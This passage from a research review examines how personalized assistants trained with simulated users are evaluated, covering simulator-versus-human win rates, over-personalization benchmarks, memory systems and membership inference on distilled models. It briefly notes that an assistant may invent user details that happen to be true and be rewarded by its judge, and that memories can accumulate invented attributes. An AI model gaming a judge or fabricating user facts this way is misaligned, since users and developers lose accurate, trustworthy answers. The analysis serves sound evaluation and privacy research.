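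In the user study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each talked to two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better response at each turn. The first two rows of the table give judges' scores out of 100, and the last row gives win rates against the untrained assistant.

| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
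|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| People | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator gained 20 points with that simulator, but people in the user study didn't clearly prefer it to the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval: 46.5% to 54.9%). The interval for the other trained assistant was entirely above 50%, from 54.3% to 61.8%.

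Better role-playing narrowed the difference but didn't remove it. On a benchmark of real requests, the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one was 55.4% with plain role-playing, 61.3% when the role-playing model was told, for example, to be impatient, and 68.4% with the fine-tuned simulator. A larger role-playing model brought no significant further gain.

STaR-GATE's simulated user is also a role-playing model, and its learner did worse with unfamiliar simulators, so the benefit to people is probably smaller than the 72% win rate suggests. The study by Suh and colleagues can't show how much smaller, because it used a different training method and a smaller model, and its user study included only writing tasks.

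Fine-tuning a simulator on human text does not fully solve the problem. UserLM 8B, a specialised user simulator, scored only 62.0 on the similarity index of Zhou, Sun and colleagues, who suggest that specialised simulators struggle to follow complex role-playing instructions. A simulator for STaR-GATE would have to write like a person and stay faithful to a detailed persona.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the results hold. Such a study could also test for leakage directly. Real users know both their own lives and what they have told the assistant, so they can recognise when it has made up a detail that happens to be true, which STaR-GATE's judge might reward. After each answer, the developer could ask users whether it contained anything about them that they hadn't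 mentioned.

### Using true facts too often

An assistant can also annoy people by bringing up facts they did share, which researchers call over-personalization. A claim check would miss this because what the user shared supports every claim.

Hu and colleagues used 1,700 questions based on the long conversation histories of 20 users to test models for three faults: bringing up irrelevant personal facts, agreeing with users against the evidence, and giving nearly the same personalized answer to different questions. Adding a memory system lowered the models' overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 without memory and between 38.0 and 77.6 with it.

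This test is easy for the model without memory, because it has no personal facts to bring up. Memory has benefits that the test doesn't measure. On questions about past conversations, one of the more elaborate memory systems scored 77.9, while simple retrieval of old messages scored 48.7. But the elaborate system did worse on the test for over-personalization.

*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) reports that a memory module reduced over-personalization in Gemini 3.5 Flash but increased it in GPT-5.5. Adding 40 sensitive events to the memory lowered one model's score by 2.5 points and the other's by 5.5. Adding 40 ordinary events changed the scores by at most half a point.

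The mysterious letters in Zara's gold response suggest that training with an oracle could encourage the same fault. A developer can check for this by labelling whether each claim is relevant, as well as whether it is supported.

Stored memories also complicate claim checks. In a pilot by Sun and colleagues with only two users, GPT-5.5's memory grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125 over eight rounds of conversation, partly because the prompt told it to keep earlier entries. Once an invented detail is in the memory, later answers that repeat it will look supported. A claim check should therefore compare answers with the user's own words rather than the stored profile.

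### Whose information the teacher used

Even a model that never makes an unsupported claim might compromise privacy by revealing whose information its teacher used in training. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in training where a teacher with privileged information grades every token. They asked whether someone who already has a record, such as a medical case with its confidential annotation, can tell from the trained model whether the teacher used it. If so, that person could learn that a particular case was in an institution's training data.

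They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen training record receives a higher score than a randomly chosen unused one, where 0.5 is chance. Across 15 models trained on mathematics, medical questions or programming, their method averaged 0.875, while the best earlier method for each model averaged 0.614. Fixed reference answers revealed little about which records were used, because the learner doesn't train directly on them. New text written by the trained model showed clearer signs.

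The main experiments used a separate teacher model. In a test of self-distillation on one mathematics model, the signal was weaker but grew as training continued.

Differentially private training, which limits each record's influence and adds noise, reduced the AUROC to about 0.5. It also reduced the improvement over the untrained model, from 5.0 percentage points to 1.7 in mathematics and from 4.0 points to almost zero in medicine.

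The records in these experiments were reference answers, not descriptions of users, so the figures don't measure how easily someone could identify a persona used in training. STaR-GATE's personas are fictional, so revealing that Zara was among them would harm nobody. A developer who replaced them with real customers' profiles would need to test whether someone could identify which profiles were used, as well as test for invented details.
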